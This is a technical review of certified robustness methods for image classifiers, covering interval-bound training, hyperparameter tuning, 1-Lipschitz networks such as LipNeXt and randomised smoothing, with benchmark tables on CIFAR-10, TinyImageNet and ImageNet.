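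The people's average accuracy on these images was about 64%, which was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If we assume that they would get the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%. That is close to the predicted plateau, but the match is weak evidence that the two have the same cause. The images were designed to fool the network, not people. They are also only 32 pixels wide, and perhaps a third of the human errors would have occurred on the unaltered versions too.

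An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. Some of these images clearly show a different object from the original. For example, one horse now looks like another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

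These shared mistakes make up about 11% of the images that fooled the network. At almost the same radius, Afzal and colleagues found that a person might accept the network's label for 5.7% of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples they checked. The comparison is loose because the criteria and networks differ. Still, we would expect a higher share for a robust network, since meaningless patterns no longer fool it and an attack has to change what the picture seems to show.

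### How interval bounds enter the loss

Certified training approaches the worst-case loss from the other side. Instead of searching for a bad image, it computes interval bounds for the whole perturbation set and puts the lowest possible margin into the loss. Suppose again that the true smallest margin is 0.3, and that the interval bound is −0.5:

| Margin used in the loss | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
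| Lowest margin PGD found | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| True smallest margin | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Interval bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Reducing this bound also limits the true worst-case loss. The bound is computed from the weights using simple operations, so it is possible to calculate how to change each weight to reduce it. The intervals are far too wide to be useful at the start, so training usually begins with ε = 0 and increases it over many passes through the data.

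Networks trained on linear relaxations consistently do worse than networks trained on intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier research for the explanation that a tighter relaxation makes the loss jump more as the weights change, so the loss is harder to minimise.

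Training on intervals alone restricts the network severely, so newer methods mix the two approaches. MTL-IBP uses

α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack).

With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.49, which is below the true worst case of 0.55, so a low training loss no longer guarantees robustness. After training, a verifier such as α,β-CROWN tries to prove that each test image is robust. SABR, another mixed method, computes intervals for a smaller box around an image that an attack has found.

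### The price in standard accuracy

Melis and colleagues proposed AD-CERT, which uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. A student network of the same design learns to match the teacher's class probabilities even when the student's input is under attack, and an interval loss makes the student easier to verify. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.25, the loss term for matching the teacher is lowest when the student's "cat" score exceeds its "dog" score by log(0.7/0.25), or about 1.03. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, so its loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows.

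The table compares teacher and student networks, all with seven layers. The first two figures in each pair of columns are for the teacher and the student, and only the last column gives proven results.

| Dataset and ε | Standard, teacher | Standard, student | Attacked, teacher | Attacked, student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
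| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point, but its standard accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's. The teachers' certified accuracy appears to be close to zero, but that estimate is based on only ten images per teacher. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of these images in 1,000 seconds.

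On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues also varied α, the weight of the interval loss. As they lowered it, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Changing only the training, with the same architecture and data, can therefore lower certified accuracy while improving accuracy under attack.

They then compared AD-CERT with De Palma's method, which trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy, compared with 59.80% for De Palma's method. But the published figure for De Palma's method is 64.60%, with higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT. Most of the 5.4-point gap could therefore come from the choice of teacher and settings.

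### What careful tuning changed

Kaulen and colleagues examined how much such settings matter by automatically searching 300 combinations for each training method and benchmark. The search covered the learning rate, the training radius, the length of each phase and the weights in the loss. They kept every combination for which no other did better on both standard and certified accuracy. The table lists some of their results next to earlier published ones, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second. CROWN-IBP is an older method that combines interval bounds with a linear relaxation.

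| Training method | Dataset and ε | Earlier result | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| Interval bounds only | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
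| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, the oldest training method gives as many provably robust images as one of the newest, so newer methods have added very little there. On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP scores about 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues had presented as the state of the art.

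The tuned figures are somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test images, as is common in the field. When they used held-out training images instead for CIFAR-10, the test results were almost always worse.

Repeated runs by Kaulen and colleagues help with a question that Le and Cao left open. For certified training, the standard deviation across three seeds was at most about 0.5 points, compared with up to 28.9 points in Le and Cao's ordinarily trained MNIST networks. Three seeds are few, but the difference is so large that gains of a few points from certified training are much less likely to be luck.

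Network size had a modest effect. Mao and colleagues had found that width helped certified training slightly and that depth stopped helping at about seven layers. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues tuned five designs with five to nine layers and several widths. The wide seven-layer network gave very good results but was not always the best. With SABR, more than half of the best combinations used the standard width, and a five-layer network was among the best for both MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

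### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A different approach is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. Suppose a change of ℓ2 length r in the image can move the whole list of class scores by at most r. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz. If the correct class leads by m, the shortest movement that erases the lead lowers the leading score by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2. Its length is

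√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2.

Therefore, no change to the image shorter than m/√2 can alter the label. For example, a lead of 2.1 gives a certified radius of 1.48. Brau and colleagues state the general rule that, if the constant is L, the radius is m/(L√2) for ℓ2 changes and m/(2L) for ℓ∞ changes, where L is measured in the same norm as the change.

Computing this certificate takes one run of the network. There are no unstable neurons to split, so there is no search that could run out of time on a larger network. The certificate can still be too small if the scores change more slowly than the 1-Lipschitz limit allows and the margins are correspondingly narrow.

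Multiplying the layers' norms usually gives a very loose Lipschitz bound. But if every layer preserves distances, as a rotation does, each norm is exactly 1, and so is their product. Matrices that preserve length are called orthogonal, and most recent networks of this kind use them or close approximations. They are hard to train because an ordinary training step changes each weight separately, so the matrix stops being orthogonal. Earlier methods had to make it orthogonal again with slow computations at every step. Most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters, and gains levelled off quickly in larger ones.

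### The design of LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed much of this extra computation and trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Their training step multiplies each orthogonal matrix X by a small rotation:

X ← X · exp(A), with exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here I is the identity matrix, and A is a small skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. For any such A, exp(A) is orthogonal. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by some angle θ.

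Large networks train in small steps, so the first few terms of the sum are enough. With θ = 0.03 radians, stopping after A²/2 changes a vector's length by about one part in ten million. Such errors add up over thousands of steps, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

These matrices mix the features at one position in the image. To combine neighbouring positions, which a classifier also has to do, most image networks use convolutions, which take weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single feature, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. An averaging filter can turn a pattern of fine stripes and its negative into the same flat grey.

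LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions. Each block shifts one sixteenth of the features up by one position, one sixteenth down, one sixteenth left and one sixteenth right, and leaves the rest in place. Without these shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The network also replaces ReLU with an absolute value, applied to three quarters of the features. ReLU sets all negative values to zero, which removes differences between them that could have widened the margin.

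The certificate assumes exactly orthogonal matrices and exact arithmetic, so the rounding problems that Szász and colleagues described can affect it as they affect other proofs.

### More parameters or more images

The next table shows certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii for 32-layer LipNeXt networks of different widths. The artificial images come from a generator trained on pictures like those in CIFAR-10.

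| Dataset | Parameters | Artificial images | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 million | No | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
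| TinyImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10 without extra images, the larger network had higher certified accuracy at the smallest radius and lower certified accuracy at the other two. No verifier timed out, so timeouts can't explain the drop. Hu and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images without becoming equally robust on new ones. They don't report attacked accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the drop reflects real counterexamples.

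Adding artificial images raised the 256-million-parameter network's accuracy from 43.3% to 54.9% at the largest radius. Doubling the parameters as well added less than one percentage point. This fits Prach and Lampert's finding that a shortage of data is the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has twice as many training images, and the larger network did better there at every radius, even without artificial images.

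Extra parameters also help much less when the network is poorly designed. An earlier 1-Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet at 36/255. The smallest LipNeXt network in the table reaches 32.0% with about a seventeenth as many parameters.

### ImageNet at one and two billion parameters

Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to separate the effects of width and depth, and certified them at an ℓ2 radius of 1. A change of this length can turn one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1. The same change spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph shifts each value by 0.0026, which is less than one step of an 8-bit file.

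| Layers | Width | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 multiplies the number of parameters by about 16 and adds 7.1 points of certified accuracy, or roughly 1.8 points each time the number of parameters doubles. At every width, between 56% and 58% of the network's correct answers are certified. The gain in certified accuracy therefore comes mostly from classifying more images correctly, and there is no sign that the added correct answers are unusually fragile.

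Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers. With the total fixed at a billion parameters, 32 layers did best, at 30.0%, though the differences were small. The paper lists the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 in two experiments, with 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. Differences of one or two points between shapes may therefore come from the training run or its settings. The gain from width is too large and too regular to be explained by such variation.

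On all 1,000 classes, they trained separate networks for two radii. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier 1-Lipschitz designs.

| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Standard / certified at 36/255 | Standard / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
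| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points of certified accuracy at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger. Both networks are far larger than branch and bound can handle on most photographs. But BRONet came within half a point of the largest network at 36/255 with less than a twentieth of the parameters, because it also trained on artificial images. LipNeXt has not been trained that way on ImageNet, so its limit with more data is unknown.

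### Randomised smoothing for pixel noise

Randomised smoothing can also certify against ℓ2 changes to the pixels. If the top class has probability at least p_A under the added noise and we allow all the remaining probability to go to one rival, the earlier formula for the certified radius becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. With 99.9% confidence, p_A is then at least 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.95, however robust the classifier is. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise.

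The strongest earlier methods passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and then classified the result. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single vision transformer to do both jobs. They first trained it to give similar internal descriptions to the same picture at neighbouring noise levels and different descriptions to different pictures, then trained it further on noisy pictures with class labels.

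The comparison covers two network sizes, tested on 500 ImageNet photographs with 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. The larger network has twice as many layers and some wider internal layers. The table gives certified accuracy, with a 99.9% confidence level for each certificate.

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million parameters | 76.8% | 63.0% | 45.6% | 34.8% | 28.0% | 22.6% |
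| 177 million parameters | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% |

The larger network did better at every radius, and Lei and colleagues report the same trend when they include a version with 25 million parameters. The one-point gain at a radius of 0.5 is only five photographs and could be chance. The gain at a radius of 1 is 28 photographs, which is less likely to be chance, although Lei and colleagues trained each size only once.

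For each radius, Lei and colleagues report the best result from networks tuned to different amounts of noise, so no single classifier achieves a whole row of the table. The version of the larger network that reaches 25.0% at a radius of 2.5 has a standard accuracy of 57.2%, about 20 points below the 77.4% in the first column.

At a radius of 1, the smoothed classifier's 51.2% is more than twice the 22.4% of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. But LipNeXt's certificate is a proof about the network and takes one run, while the smoothed classifier's took 1 minute 41 seconds per photograph on a GPU and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider even that risk unacceptable where security requires absolute guarantees. When all the noisy copies agree, doubling their number reduces the risk to one in a million for the same radius.
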